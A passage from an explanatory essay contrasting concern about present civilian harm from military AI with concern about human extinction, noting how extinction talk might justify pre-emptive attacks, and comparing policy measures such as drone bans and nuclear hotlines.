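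Others think that harm to civilians today is reason enough to act. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is transforming conflict and peace* describes Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war as testing grounds for military AI, and warns that its use is developing faster than the law. The deaths of three people at a petrol station can justify a rule that people must be able to stop a weapon after launch, without any estimate of the chance of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* reports the criticism that concern about humanity's distant future can draw attention away from people who are already suffering, particularly marginalised and Indigenous peoples.

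Talk of extinction can itself be dangerous. According to the review, governments could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian rule. Some strategists already propose that countries deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries. A leader who believed that a rival's AI could end humanity might attack its data centres first and start a war.

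People with these different concerns can support many, but not all, of the same measures. For example, a ban on drones that hunt people would protect civilians but would not affect AI in nuclear warning systems, while a hotline between nuclear powers would not protect a family living 14 kilometres from the front against those drones.
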